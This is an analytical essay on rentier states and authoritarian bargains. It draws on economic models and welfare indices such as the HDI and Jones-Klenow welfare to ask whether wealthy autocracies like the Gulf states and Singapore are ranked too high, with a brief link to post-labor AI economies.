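# Rentier states and the authoritarian bargain as evidence about comfortable powerlessness

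## What rentier states and authoritarian bargains are, and what they can test

A rentier state gets most of its income from rents, usually on oil or gas, rather than from its citizens' work, so it doesn't need to tax them. Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are the standard examples. Scholars of the Middle East developed the term from 1970 onwards, largely to explain why some countries grew rich without becoming democratic. They often pair it with the authoritarian bargain, an unwritten exchange in which rulers supply income, jobs or services and citizens accept exclusion from power. Governments that don't rely on oil, such as Singapore's and China's, have offered a similar bargain through fast economic growth.

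These countries are useful for thinking about welfare because many of their citizens live well but have little political voice, meaning the power to choose, remove or constrain those who govern them. In the oil states, citizens also have little economic leverage, the power people have because others lose something when they withhold work, taxes or purchases. Comfortable powerlessness means a high material standard of living without political voice or economic leverage. A welfare measure based on income will tend to rank such countries high, and it is an open question whether it ranks them too high.

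### Rent and the rentier state

Rent is income from owning a scarce asset, beyond what it costs to produce. If, say, a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $10 to extract, about $60 of the price is rent. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, draws on Adam Smith's distinction between wages and profit, which help determine the price of a good, and rent, which results from it. When the world price of oil rises, the owner of a field receives more without doing anything extra. Beblawi also counts as rent Suez Canal tolls, pipeline royalties and superpower aid to strategically located countries. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, widens the idea to include gains that governments create by manipulating their own economies, and thinks the literature has overemphasized oil.

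The Iranian scholar Hossein Mahdavy introduced the concept of the rentier state in a 1970 essay on Iran. He used the term for countries that regularly receive substantial rent from abroad, and he placed the turning point for the Middle East at roughly 1950 to 1956, after which Iran's growth had different sources than in earlier decades. The idea caught on only after 1987, when Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani published *The Rentier State*. According to a short history by the Gulf Research Meeting, neither editor knew of Mahdavy's essay at the time, but Beblawi's chapter cites it. Abdulla (1999), in *The State in Oil Rentier Economies*, observes that Mahdavy concentrated on the state and left its ties with the economy largely unexamined, while Beblawi put the economy first.

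Beblawi sets four conditions for a rentier state. Rents must predominate, since every economy has some. They must come from abroad, because residents can pay rent to one another only if some of them do productive work. Only a few people can be involved in generating the rent, while the rest distribute or spend it. The government must be the main recipient of the rent. A country that lives on tourism does not qualify, even though it sells a natural endowment to foreigners, because most of its people work to serve the visitors. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met all four conditions. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue, and 2 to 3 percent of the labor force produced the oil wealth that made up 60 to 80 percent of GDP.

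The money reached people in several ways. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, wanted the leading families to have a stake in the new state, so he had the government buy land at prices that had little to do with market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates did the same within a decade or two. Across the oil states, governments gave jobs to most citizens who wanted them, provided free or nearly free schooling and health care, and collected almost no tax. Laws required foreign companies to sell through local agents, and foreigners who wanted to practise a trade worked under the name of a national sponsor, the *kafil*, who took a share of the proceeds. Citizenship itself became an asset. During Kuwait's stock market boom, the government reserved shares in new companies for each citizen, and people who did not want their shares sold the right to them, using their citizenship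 certificates as proof.

The theory also links how a state is financed to how much say its citizens have. The definition does not guarantee this link, so anyone who claims it has to show it. Beblawi holds that citizens who pay virtually no taxes are far less demanding about political participation. Kuwait is an awkward case for him. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) reported that petroleum supplied over 90 percent of the Kuwaiti government's income, yet the country had lively parliamentary elections with 70 percent turnout, and members of parliament called ministers to testify about possible corruption. The emir suspended that parliament in 2024.

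The Gulf states have also changed since the 1980s. Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* describes governments that court foreign capital, plan for life after oil and tolerate weak legislatures, but give up no real power. A paper from the Belfer Center disputes some writers' claim that new taxes and large sovereign wealth funds prove the Gulf has left rents behind. The review *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* (2023) likewise concludes that Gulf rulers have relied more heavily on rents since the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010 and 2011. The rentier label therefore still fits, although the percentages from the 1980s are out of date.

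### The authoritarian bargain and performance legitimacy

Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, define the bargain as an implicit arrangement in which citizens give up political influence in exchange for public spending. They apply the term to every state that falls short of full democracy, including those that allow limited voting. In Mexico, one of their examples, the ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party gave organized labor numerous benefits for many years, and labor groups in turn supported its restrictions on political freedom. Such a bargain does not require oil, since rulers in South Korea reached one with large conglomerates.

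"Bargain" is a slightly misleading word. Most of the people it covers were never offered a political voice, so their silence is weak evidence that they prefer the money. Repression makes that evidence weaker still because, as Desai and colleagues note, citizens under a dictator may feign support while they conspire to rebel. In the pure form of the bargain, a ruler pays people instead of repressing them, and in formal models the payment is the price of preventing an uprising. Real dictatorships generally both pay and repress, so an outsider who sees a calm and prosperous country cannot easily tell how much of the calm comes from the prosperity.

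Performance legitimacy is acceptance of a government because it delivers growth and order, not because citizens chose it. Unlike a bargain, it depends on belief, since a person can take the ruler's money and still think the ruler has no right to rule. Singapore is the usual example. A Council on Foreign Relations article credits the governing People's Action Party with genuine popular legitimacy, earned by turning the city into a global financial hub, even though observers such as Freedom House call the electoral environment restricted. Stanford CDDRL's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy* distinguishes legitimacy through delivery from legitimacy through democratic procedure and lists China, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Singapore as countries that have delivered.

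The political scientist Samuel Huntington saw this kind of legitimacy mainly as a weakness. In *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991), he tried to explain why at least 30 countries became democratic between 1974 and 1990. One of his five causes was that authoritarian governments, in a world that widely accepted democratic values, had come to depend on performing well and then failed to do so. Democratic governments could more easily survive a decade of poor performance because their claim to rule did not rest on results alone.

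### Where the money comes from

Oil states and growth-based regimes can both have rising incomes, good public services and no real chance of voting the rulers out, but they differ in what the government needs from its people. Luciani, quoted by Gray, distinguished states that allocate income from abroad from states that "ride their domestic economies". An allocating government does not grow richer when its citizens become more productive. Luciani concluded that it needs a spending policy but no real economic policy.

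Singapore and China, by contrast, depend on their citizens' work. Citizens work in the firms that produce the wealth, and the state is funded by taxes and other income from that activity. The government loses money if it lets the schools decay or drives skilled people abroad, so citizens keep economic leverage even though they may have little political voice. If Singaporeans live well, it may be because their government needs their work. Growth-based regimes are therefore good evidence on whether people can be content without a vote, but poor evidence on how rulers treat people they do not need.

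Growth can endanger these rulers in a way that oil money may not. Another of Huntington's five causes was the economic growth of the 1960s, which raised living standards, spread education and greatly enlarged the urban middle class in many countries. On his account, an authoritarian government that depends on growth can be weakened if growth falters, but continued growth also helps create people who will want a say in government.

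Citizens of oil states also have some leverage. Gray argues that even a government with ample rents needs a basic level of toleration from society. He points to Saudi Arabia, where the population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980 and oil income per person never returned to its 1970s level. The government has had to find respectable jobs for young Saudis because it fears the consequences of leaving them idle. Their leverage comes from being able to cause trouble, and it is probably less dependable than that of people whose work funds the government.

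### Rich and poor rentier states

Oil rents do not by themselves make citizens comfortable. *The Intelligence Curse*, a set of essays on AI and economic power, quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had natural resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small entourage controlled the money.

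Equatorial Guinea shows how badly a rentier state can treat its population, but its people are powerless without being comfortable, so it can't help test whether comfort makes up for a lack of power. Only rich rentier states such as Qatar and Kuwait can. However, their rulers chose to share the rents, or found it prudent to, so a reader who knew only those states would think that rents lead to generosity.

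Writers on AI turned to these states because they wanted a precedent for a post-labor economy, where machines do nearly all valuable work and wages are a small part of income. No such economy exists, but rentier states come closest to having wealth that does not depend on what their citizens produce. *The Intelligence Curse*, a work of advocacy, likens advanced AI to oil because it takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and those who live on its revenue would not need ordinary people as taxpayers or employees. The title refers to the claim that these owners would lose the incentive to invest in people. The essays focus mainly on the risk of an outcome like Equatorial Guinea's. The Gulf states suggest that people might instead be well provided for but have no leverage over those who provide for them. Even there the parallel is loose, because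 migrants do much of the work that keeps Gulf nationals comfortable, whereas machines would do that work in a post-labor economy.

### What would count as a misranking

An income measure such as GDP per person can be wrong about welfare only by ranking two societies differently from some stated standard of how well people live. Suppose that country A has an average income of 100 and no elections, and that country B has an average income of 80 and is a democracy. The income measure ranks A first. That ranking could be wrong because the measure leaves out the political voice that people value now, counts a benefit that can be revoked as if it were secure, or averages over people in very different positions. Different evidence bears on each of these errors.

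Leaving out voice makes the ranking wrong only if people in A would give up more than 20 of their 100 to have B's political rights. If they would give up 5, the measure is incomplete but the order is still right. We therefore need evidence of trade-offs: what people say they would sacrifice, where they choose to move, and whether they demand more of a government that taxes them. Surveys are useful here despite preference falsification, in which people state views they do not hold, out of fear or prudence. Desai and colleagues cite cross-national survey research in which support for revolutionary action fell with faster growth and fell further with political liberalization. This suggests that people value political freedom for more than its effect on growth, but it does not show how much income they would give up for it.

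A second reason to want political voice is that it protects what one already has. This reason belongs with the problem of revocable benefits, and including it under political voice as well would count it twice. Suppose that A's income of 100 has a 3 percent chance each year of falling permanently to 40, while B's income of 80 is safe. A's expected income drops below B's in the fourteenth year, but A's recorded annual income stays at 100 until the fall happens. In Beblawi's account, much of what Gulf citizens receive began as a favor from the ruler, granted at his discretion. Such discretion can also be used generously. After Kuwait's stock market crashed in 1982, the government refused to repeat an earlier rescue but still compensated "small" investors, a group that included people with claims of up to $6.75 million.

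Two kinds of evidence bear on whether citizens' benefits are secure: what rulers did when they could afford to pay but no longer had to, and what happened when the money ran short. *Rentier State Theory 50 years on* recounts that Venezuelans suffered malnutrition and shortages of medicine when the oil price fell between 2013 and 2016, but this does not show what their government would have done with plenty of money. Cuts made after the danger of revolt had passed, while the government could still afford the benefits, would be stronger evidence. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts such cuts, arguing that a regime that bought peace under threat can always return to repression. Democracies cut benefits too, so the test is whether autocracies cut them faster or deeper.

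The most mechanical error is averaging incomes across nationals and migrants. Take an invented state with 15 nationals who each have 200,000 a year and 85 migrant workers who each have 20,000. The average is 47,000, which is less than a quarter of a national's income and more than double a migrant's. Beblawi described two such communities in the Gulf, where nationals had political rights and rents, while expatriates earned wages and were part of the labor force but not of the society. The gap widened as the oil money grew, with governments restricting foreigners' professional mobility and political integration more tightly in the affluent 1970s than in the leaner 1960s. Separate figures for nationals and migrants avoid the error, along with a third for the rulers' circle where it keeps most of the money, as in Equatorial Guinea. Even then, how well off the migrants seem depends on the standard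 of comparison. They are badly off compared with the nationals, but Beblawi thought that most expatriates lived far better in the Gulf than they had at home.

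## Theories of why rulers pay citizens and withhold voice

### Bargaining over taxes

One influential theory holds that rulers give people a say because they need tax revenue. People can avoid taxes by hiding their goods, working less or leaving. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that a ruler who depends on taxes may therefore do better by bargaining, deferring to taxpayers' wishes on policy so that they become more willing to pay. Taxpayers with more mobile assets can get better terms.

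Suppose a merchant owns goods worth 1,000 and could ship them abroad at a cost of 100. If the king demands more than 100 and offers nothing in return, the merchant will leave and the king will get nothing. If the king agrees to spend the money on protecting trade routes, which the merchant values at 60, the merchant will pay up to 160. The king gains up to 60 by conceding on policy. A landowner cannot take a field abroad, so the king can tax it heavily and offer nothing in return, unless he fears the landowner for some other reason.

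Bates and Lien wanted to explain both the origins and the limits of democracy, with the rise of parliaments in Western Europe in mind. In their model, influence goes to the groups that can most easily move their business out of the state's reach, and a ruler has no reason to give it to people who own little or cannot leave.

An oil field is even less mobile than a farm, and in a rentier state the government already controls it. The ruler can collect the revenue without anyone's consent, so tax bargaining gives him no reason to offer citizens a political voice or money. Many oil rulers hand out money anyway, and the usual explanation is that they fear an uprising.

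### The price of preventing a revolt

The numbers in this example are invented. A state receives oil rent of 100 per citizen. A revolt by the citizens succeeds with probability 0.3. The fighting destroys a fifth of the rent whoever wins, so citizens get 80 each if they win and nothing if they lose. Taking part costs each citizen 4, so a citizen gains 0.3 × 80 − 4 = 20 on average from revolting.

A ruler who pays each citizen 20 removes their reason to revolt and keeps 80 for himself. If he refused and they revolted, he would keep 0.7 × 80 = 56 on average, so he prefers to pay. If the probability of a successful revolt falls to 0.05, the citizens' expected gain from revolting is 0.05 × 80 − 4 = 0, and the ruler can pay nothing. Their income drops from 20 to zero because they have become less dangerous, even though the oil is worth as much as before and they are no less deserving.

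### Paying in money or in influence

The example leaves out policy, which is the other thing a ruler can offer. Desai and colleagues put both into one model. The ruler divides total rents R between himself and N citizens, who receive S in total, and he also chooses a policy x. He would like to keep all the rent and set his own favorite policy, d. Citizens accept the arrangement if it is at least as good for them as an attempt to overthrow him:

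u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p[u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p)v(d)

The left side is what a citizen gets by accepting, which is the value u of a share of the transfers plus the value v of the policy. On the right, p is the probability that an uprising succeeds. If it does, citizens take all the rents and set their favorite policy, which has a value of 1 in the model. If it fails, they get no transfers and live under the ruler's policy. The ruler looks for the mix of money and policy that satisfies the condition while giving up as little as possible. Unlike the numerical example, this model assumes that revolting doesn't itself make citizens worse off or destroy anything.

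More rent makes a successful uprising more rewarding, so the ruler must offer citizens more money or more influence over policy. It also makes him richer, so he minds giving away each dollar less, but policy concessions bother him as much as before. Transfers therefore rise, while citizens' influence over policy can go up or down. In the model, a ruler pays people and still denies them a say because oil has made payment the less painful concession.

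A larger population has roughly the reverse effect. Each citizen's share of the captured rent would be smaller. A given sum also buys less support when the ruler must split it among more people, whereas a policy concession reaches everyone. Transfers fall, and influence can again move either way. If so, payments per person should be largest in oil states with few nationals, such as Qatar. A higher chance of a successful uprising should increase both transfers and influence.

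Desai and colleagues tested these predictions on 80 non-democracies between 1975 and 1999. They measured rents by non-tax government revenue, transfers by public social spending, and influence by the Polity index, which scores how democratic a country's institutions are. Social spending was about 2 percent higher where non-tax revenue was 10 percent higher. Political rights were slightly weaker where non-tax revenue was higher, with a doubling of revenue corresponding to a drop of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers compared each country only with itself over time, the link with spending shrank by more than half and the link with rights was no longer statistically significant. They caution that such effects are hard to detect because some of their variables change little within a country.

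Two other results fit the model badly. Governments facing more instability allowed more political rights, as the model predicts, but they spent less on welfare rather than more, perhaps because they had less money. Governments with larger military budgets allowed fewer rights but spent more on welfare. If a strong army makes an uprising less likely to succeed, the ruler should need to offer less of both. The evidence that rulers with rents spend more on their citizens is therefore stronger than the evidence for the model's explanation of why they do.

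The test also departs from the model's definition of "influence," which is how close policy comes to what citizens want. It uses the Polity index, which measures institutions. A ruler can adopt a popular policy without changing institutions, and so keep full power to reverse it the next year.

### Why citizens may not trust a promise

The model covers a single round in which the ruler pays and the citizens stay at home. A bargain that lasts for years has a further problem, because protesters cannot fill the streets forever and the ruler has little reason to keep paying once they go home. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which someone would gain by making a promise but cannot make others believe it because they can see that he will later want to break it.

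Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's 2006 theory of democratization, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) summarize it in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divides society into rich and poor. When the poor can credibly threaten a revolution, the rich may give them democracy, because that commits the rich to the redistribution needed to calm the poor. If the rich only promised money, they could break the promise once the threat had passed.

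Suppose the oil in the invented state will last ten years, but the citizens can revolt only in the first. A successful revolt would bring them 80 a year, or 800 in total, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 800 − 4 = 236. If they trust the ruler, he can prevent a revolt by promising them 23.6 a year, which he can easily afford. If they expect him to stop paying after the first year, only that year's payment counts, and even the entire rent of 100 is less than 236. Since money alone cannot prevent the revolt in that case, he has to offer something that will still bind him in the second year, such as a vote on how to divide the rent.

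The ruler may refuse to grant the vote if he would lose too much by it. After a revolt he would keep 0.7 × 800 = 560 on average, so he will accept an arrangement that costs him up to 440, or 44 a year. If he expects voters to take 50 a year, he would rather fight. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argues that existing theories commonly overlook what the ruler stands to lose. Sharing power makes his promise more believable, but it also makes the opposition better able to use force, and the opposition cannot easily promise not to do so. The ruler may then refuse to share power even though refusing sets off a revolt.

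Acemoglu and Robinson's argument gives the problem of revocable benefits a theoretical basis. If they are right, an income of 23.6 is likely to last if citizens can defend it with a vote, but not if it depends on this year's protests.

### Mass pacification or neglect

Theorists who assume that rulers want to stay in power disagree about how generous an oil-rich ruler will be. Rentier theory, as Beblawi and others developed it, implies that the ruler will buy off most citizens. Other theorists expect a ruler who does not need a productive population to keep much of the money, reward a small circle of supporters and leave everyone else poor.

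Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, try to explain how rulers can expropriate their citizens' wealth, spend it on their own glory or consumption, and still stay in power. They argue in part that citizens must cooperate to depose such a ruler, and that where institutions are weak he can break up this cooperation by playing people off against one another. Suppose a revolt in the invented oil state needs both the north and the south. The ruler can pay 20 to each northerner and nothing to southerners, which halves his bill if the regions are equally large. If he can wait until one region proposes a revolt and then buy off the other, he may not have to pay anyone in a normal year.

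Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which a leader survives by satisfying a winning coalition, the group whose support he needs. He can give its members private rewards or provide public goods for everyone. Public goods make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but some, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also make it easier to organize a revolt.

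A leader facing revolt can provide more public goods, so that people have less reason to rebel, or cut them, so that people are less able to. In one numerical example, revolt threatens leaders whose coalitions have between 39 and 662 members. With a smaller coalition, citizens are too disorganized to rebel, and with a larger one they are reasonably content. Within that range, leaders with coalitions of up to 494 members prefer to cut public goods, and the rest prefer to expand them.

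When a leader cuts public goods, the silenced and isolated population produces less and pays less tax. Leaders with oil revenue or foreign aid depend less on these taxes, since that money arrives whether or not citizens are productive. It also makes power more valuable, which increases the temptation to rebel. A leader with a small coalition has another reason to cut public goods, because supporters who live on private rewards have more to lose if a successor leaves them out, so they become more loyal and he can pay them less. He would also gain from shrinking the coalition, but members who expect a purge will desert him first, so he has to carry it out without warning. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite Saddam Hussein as a leader who did this. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, he read out the names of 68 alleged plotters at a meeting of senior officials. Guards led them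 away, and the remaining officials cheered.

The theories differ mainly over whether a ruler can change the danger of revolt. Desai and colleagues treat that danger as fixed when the ruler chooses his offer, so more rent means more money for citizens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume he can influence it. The hypothetical oil state shows how much this difference matters.

| Rent per citizen | Probability that a revolt succeeds | Smallest transfer that prevents it |
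|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 44 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 4 |

If the probability stays at 0.3, doubling the rent more than doubles the transfer. But suppose the ruler can reduce the probability to 0.05 by paying for informers and closing newspapers. At a rent of 100, this saves him 20 per citizen, so he will do it if it costs less than that. At a rent of 200, it saves him 40. An oil boom therefore makes him more generous if he cannot keep people from organizing, and more willing to spend on repression if he can. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog tested the predictions of pacification and neglect against each other, and they also focus on whether rulers face a credible threat from the mass of the population.

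Rulers may also neglect some public goods more than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their theory on data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, using an index of public goods that help people organize. The index combined civil liberties, the number of radios, general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. In countries with the smallest coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil or aid income worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a decline in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. Where coalitions were large, the extra income made no significant difference. However, they mention in a note that measures of health did not depend strongly on oil and aid in the same way.

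Their evidence is thus compatible with a ruler who builds good hospitals and bans demonstrations, which is roughly how the rich Gulf monarchies behave. It supports the prediction that rents lead rulers to withhold voice more strongly than the prediction that rents leave people sick and poor. It also gives less support for the role of revolt than the theory requires, because oil exports were associated with a lower index in small-coalition countries even where unrest was declining, and the estimated effect there was no smaller.

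### When the ruler also needs taxes

Rent is rarely a government's only income. Suppose each citizen in the invented state also pays 50 in tax out of wages, and the probability of a successful revolt is only 0.05. The ruler then has no reason to concede anything out of fear of revolt. But if the citizens stop working for the year, he loses 50 per citizen, so he would concede any amount below that to keep them at work. This second reason to concede applies even when he is certain to win any fight.

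How much the citizens get depends on whether they or the ruler can hold out longer. During a strike they lose their wages, while the ruler still has his oil income of 100. Rent weakens their position even where they pay tax, because it lets the ruler survive a stoppage that would ruin a government with no other revenue. Citizens also need to organize to strike, and a ruler who can break up demonstrations can often do the same to unions.

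People can withhold taxes without gathering a crowd, though, by working less, hiding income or emigrating. Coercion is a poor remedy, because a government can force people to work on a building site but cannot easily make them run a bank well. This extends Bates and Lien's argument about mobile assets to skill and effort. Taxes also ease the commitment problem, because they fall due every year. Citizens in the ten-year example could punish a broken promise only in the first year, but taxpayers can do so whenever the ruler next needs their money.

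Voice may also depend little on what citizens can withhold. In *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015) ask why powerful elites often respect elections in countries where ordinary people are weak and lack civil liberties and a free press. They argue that competitive elections make power-sharing within the elite credible. Rival factions might accept defeat today if they can expect another chance later. If this is right, citizens could keep the vote after losing their economic leverage, for as long as the elite needed elections to settle its own disputes. They might gain little from it, since the theory also covers democratizations that do not redistribute income.

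### How far the models can take the argument

In these models, a purely self-interested ruler may be generous or stingy with the same oil income, depending on how dangerous his citizens are, how cheaply he can reduce that danger, and whether he needs their work. A benefit can also be large but insecure. Anyone who argues that rents always produce comfort, or always produce misery, has to explain why these conditions would always turn out the same way.

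Models cannot show how often the conditions hold, and some conditions, such as the probability that a revolt in Qatar would succeed, cannot be observed directly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated the threat by counting demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions and comparing the total with the one from five years earlier, and they call the result primitive. The threat is hard to measure partly because rulers act to prevent the events that would reveal it. In the invented state, a population that receives 20 and one that receives nothing both stay quiet, so a count of protests would be the same for both.

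The models also simplify in ways that affect their use as evidence about welfare. Desai and colleagues study only bargains that prevent an uprising, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith study only cases in which the leader survives every period, but real rulers sometimes misjudge their citizens and fall. The ruler in both models also does not care about the people he governs. A real ruler might pay 20 when the threat required nothing, out of piety, affection or a wish for a good name, and a theory of self-interest would not explain that. How much weight to put on such motives matters more in a post-labor economy, where citizens would have little work to withhold. A self-interested ruler would then have little reason to pay them unless he feared revolt, which AI may make less likely to succeed.

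## How welfare indices score these states

In models of the authoritarian bargain, a citizen's position depends on how much the ruler pays and whether the ruler will have to keep paying. Most welfare indices describe a single year, so they capture current payments much better than whether those payments will have to continue. The indices also differ in what they add to income, which changes how rich autocracies rank. Neither of the two indices examined here gives any weight to political voice.

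### Income, human development and freedom

The best-known alternative to GDP per person is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates from life expectancy, schooling and income. The 2025 edition ranked the United Arab Emirates 15th, ahead of the United States, according to Gulf News' *UAE climbs rankings on UN human development index* (2025). The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain ranks third in Arab world in 2025 UN Human Development report* listed Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait lower, but all three were in roughly the top third of countries. Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, puts the same four states near the bottom. The freedom scores below come from its *Countries and Territories* and cover events in 2025.

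| Country | Human development rank | Freedom score (out of 100) | Political rights (out of 40) | Civil liberties (out of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2 | 99 | 39 | 60 |
| Singapore | 13 | 48 | 19 | 29 |
| United Arab Emirates | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Saudi Arabia | 37 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Qatar | 43 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| Kuwait | 52 | 30 | 7 | 23 |

Freedom House gives South Korea 83 for freedom, including 33 for political rights. China scores 9 for freedom, the same as Saudi Arabia. China's political rights score is −2, which is possible because Freedom House subtracts points from governments that deliberately change the ethnic composition of a territory.

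Among the four Gulf states in the table, the ranking by human development is nearly the reverse of the ranking by freedom. Kuwait has the highest freedom score and ranks lowest on development. Four countries are far too few to show that one causes the other, but they show that a high development score doesn't mean citizens have a political voice.

The total freedom score measures voice only loosely, because its civil liberties component covers much besides voice. Freedom House gives Qatar 1 point out of 4 for freedom of movement, which includes the ability to change jobs, and 1 out of 4 for equality of opportunity and freedom from economic exploitation. Those scores probably reflect the treatment of migrant workers as much as the position of Qatari citizens. The political rights score is a closer measure of voice, and Kuwait, which suspended its parliament in 2024, now ties with Qatar on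 it.

Kuwait's low development rank has little to do with politics. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) puts its income per person at $56,612 and ranks it 29 places lower on human development than on income. Oman's income per person is only $36,096, but its human development score is slightly higher, at 0.858 against Kuwait's 0.852.

UNDP scores life expectancy, income and education from 0 to 1 and takes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. Kuwait gets about 0.93 for a life expectancy of 80.4 years and 0.96 for income, but only 0.70 for education, because its adults have completed an average of 7.6 years of school. Oman gets 0.92, 0.89 and 0.77, and its adults have completed an average of 11.9 years. Kuwait's income is more than 50% higher than Oman's, but because the income component uses logarithms, Kuwait's income score is only 0.07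 higher. Oman's lead in education outweighs this, so Oman scores higher overall.

Uruguay also ranks above Kuwait, with a score of 0.862 on about half the income. The index does not measure political freedom, so Uruguay would still rank higher if it were a dictatorship with equally good schools. Someone who cares about political voice might agree with the order anyway, because Uruguay is a democracy with a freedom score of 97.

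If UNDP added voice to the index by dividing the freedom score by 100 and using it as a fourth component with equal weight, the United Arab Emirates would fall from 0.940 to 0.62, below Kuwait at 0.66, and Saudi Arabia would fall from 0.900 to 0.51. With a small enough weight, however, the ranking would not change. The index doesn't show which weight is right, because it doesn't measure how much schooling or income people would give up for a freer country. The economist Martin Ravallion has criticized "mashup indices" for this kind of arbitrariness.

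### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, cite Ravallion's complaint and try to avoid it by deriving the weights from a theory of what people want. They imagine a person who will spend his whole life in some country without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, overworked or idle, or how soon he will die. They ask what fraction of American consumption would make him indifferent between living in the United States and in that country. The answer, λ (lambda), is the country's consumption-equivalent welfare. If λ is 0.57, a life there is as good as a life in the United States on 57 percent of American consumption. On the scale used below, where the United States is 100, that country scores 57.

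In the simplest version, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of an average year:

U = e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)

Here e is life expectancy at birth, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure ℓ, and σ² is the variance of log consumption, which measures inequality. The constant ū represents the value of being alive at all. Setting American lifetime utility, with consumption multiplied by λ, equal to the other country's gives:

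log λ = [(e − e_US)/e_US] × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)
  + (log c − log c_US)
  + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US))
  − (σ² − σ²_US)/2

The four lines are the contributions of life expectancy, consumption, leisure and inequality. The first line multiplies the percentage difference in lifespan by the value of a year of life in the country being scored, so extra years count for more where people live well. Jones and Klenow choose ū so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, consistent with research on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

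Consumption enters as a logarithm because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Inequality lowers the score for the same reason. A person with equal chances of getting $10 or $40 would get $25 on average, but on this assumption would be just as satisfied with a guaranteed $20.

The leisure term, v(ℓ), penalizes long hours at an increasing rate. With Jones and Klenow's parameter values, v(ℓ) = −7.1 × (h/5,840)², where h is annual hours worked per person and 5,840 is the number of waking hours in a year. If Americans had stopped working in 2007 but consumed as much as before, their score would have risen by about 16 percent. The formula has no term for the economic leverage they would have lost.

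Jones and Klenow write that they "make no account for direct utility benefits from" the natural environment, public safety or political freedom, and they list political freedoms among the things that future work might include. Indirect benefits can still raise a country's score. If voters get better hospitals, for example, people live longer, and the life expectancy term includes the gain. The index omits only the value that people place on voice for its own sake and whatever protection voice gives their future income. Adding the full value of democracy to a country's score would therefore count its effects on health and consumption twice.

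### Singapore and Norway in 2007

Singapore and Norway were both richer than the United States in 2007, but both scored far below it in welfare. The next table breaks down the difference between income and welfare for these two countries and South Korea, with France for comparison. It expresses the terms of the formula as four multipliers. Multiplying a country's income by all four gives its welfare, apart from rounding.

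| Country | Income (US = 100) | Share of income consumed | Hours worked | Life expectancy | Inequality | Welfare (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 117.1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 56.7 |
| Norway | 112.8 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.11 | 81.0 |
| France | 70.3 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 91.5 |
| South Korea | 58.3 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 45.2 |

Households and government in Singapore consumed less than 43 percent of the country's income, about half the American share. This lowers Singapore's score from 117.1 to 59.0. Long working hours reduce it to 49.3, and longer lives raise it to 56.7. Norway consumed 46 percent of its income, which lowers its score to 62.0, but Norwegians lived longer than Americans, worked slightly less and had a more equal society.

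Norway therefore overtakes Singapore, and France overtakes both. Political voice played no part in placing these two democracies above a restricted political system. Low consumption explains most of how far each country's welfare score falls below its income, but much less of the gap that opens between Norway and Singapore. About half of that gap comes from working hours, which are 1,251 a year per person in Singapore and 780 in Norway. Another quarter comes from inequality, but Singapore's inequality multiplier of exactly 1.00 is a sign of missing data.

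Whether low consumption should count as a loss depends on what happens to the rest of the income. Jones and Klenow explain Norway's figure by the discovery of oil in the North Sea. Norwegians were saving much of the revenue to spend over many years, and a measure based on one year's consumption leaves those savings out. By that measure, a rentier state that spent all its oil money at once would score higher than one that saved half.

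The same defense works less well for Singapore. Its consumption share was only 50 percent in 1980, and it fell over the next 27 years instead of recovering as earlier investments paid off. In their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016), Jones and Klenow concede that the measure handles countries in transition poorly, but report that most differences in consumption shares persist. Singaporeans may still benefit later from what their government and firms have saved, but they have less say than Norwegians over when, so a dollar saved on their behalf may be worth less to them. The formula gives unspent income no value in either country.

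In a comparable calculation for 2004, China's income was 10.1 percent of the American level and its welfare 5.6 percent. Every component lowered China's score, and its low consumption share lowered it most. Here too, a government with strong performance legitimacy looks less successful on consumption than on output, because part of that output is investment that households have not yet benefited from.

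### Oil money and measured welfare

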